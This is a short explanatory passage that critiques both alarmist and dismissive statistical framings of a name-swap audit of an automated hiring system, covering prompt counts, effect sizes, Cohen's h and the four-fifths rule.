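The arithmetic is correct, but almost every statement is misleading. The 4,000 prompts contain only 2,000 applications, and "highly significant" sounds like a large effect. The auditors changed one name, not race. Instability could account for most of the 15%. The two 50% figures measure different things, since name A received 5% more acceptances, while the White-sounding names in the human study received 50% more callbacks. The figure of 300,000 is correct only if all 10 million people apply under name B, and the auditors didn't establish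 which rejections were wrong.

An employer could just as easily use the data to make the effect sound negligible. The name explains less than 0.1% of the variance in decisions, Cohen's *h* is less than a third of the conventional value for a small effect, and the impact ratio of 0.949 is far above the four-fifths threshold. Those figures are also correct, but an applicant couldn't tell from them that name B gets 30 fewer acceptances per 1,000.
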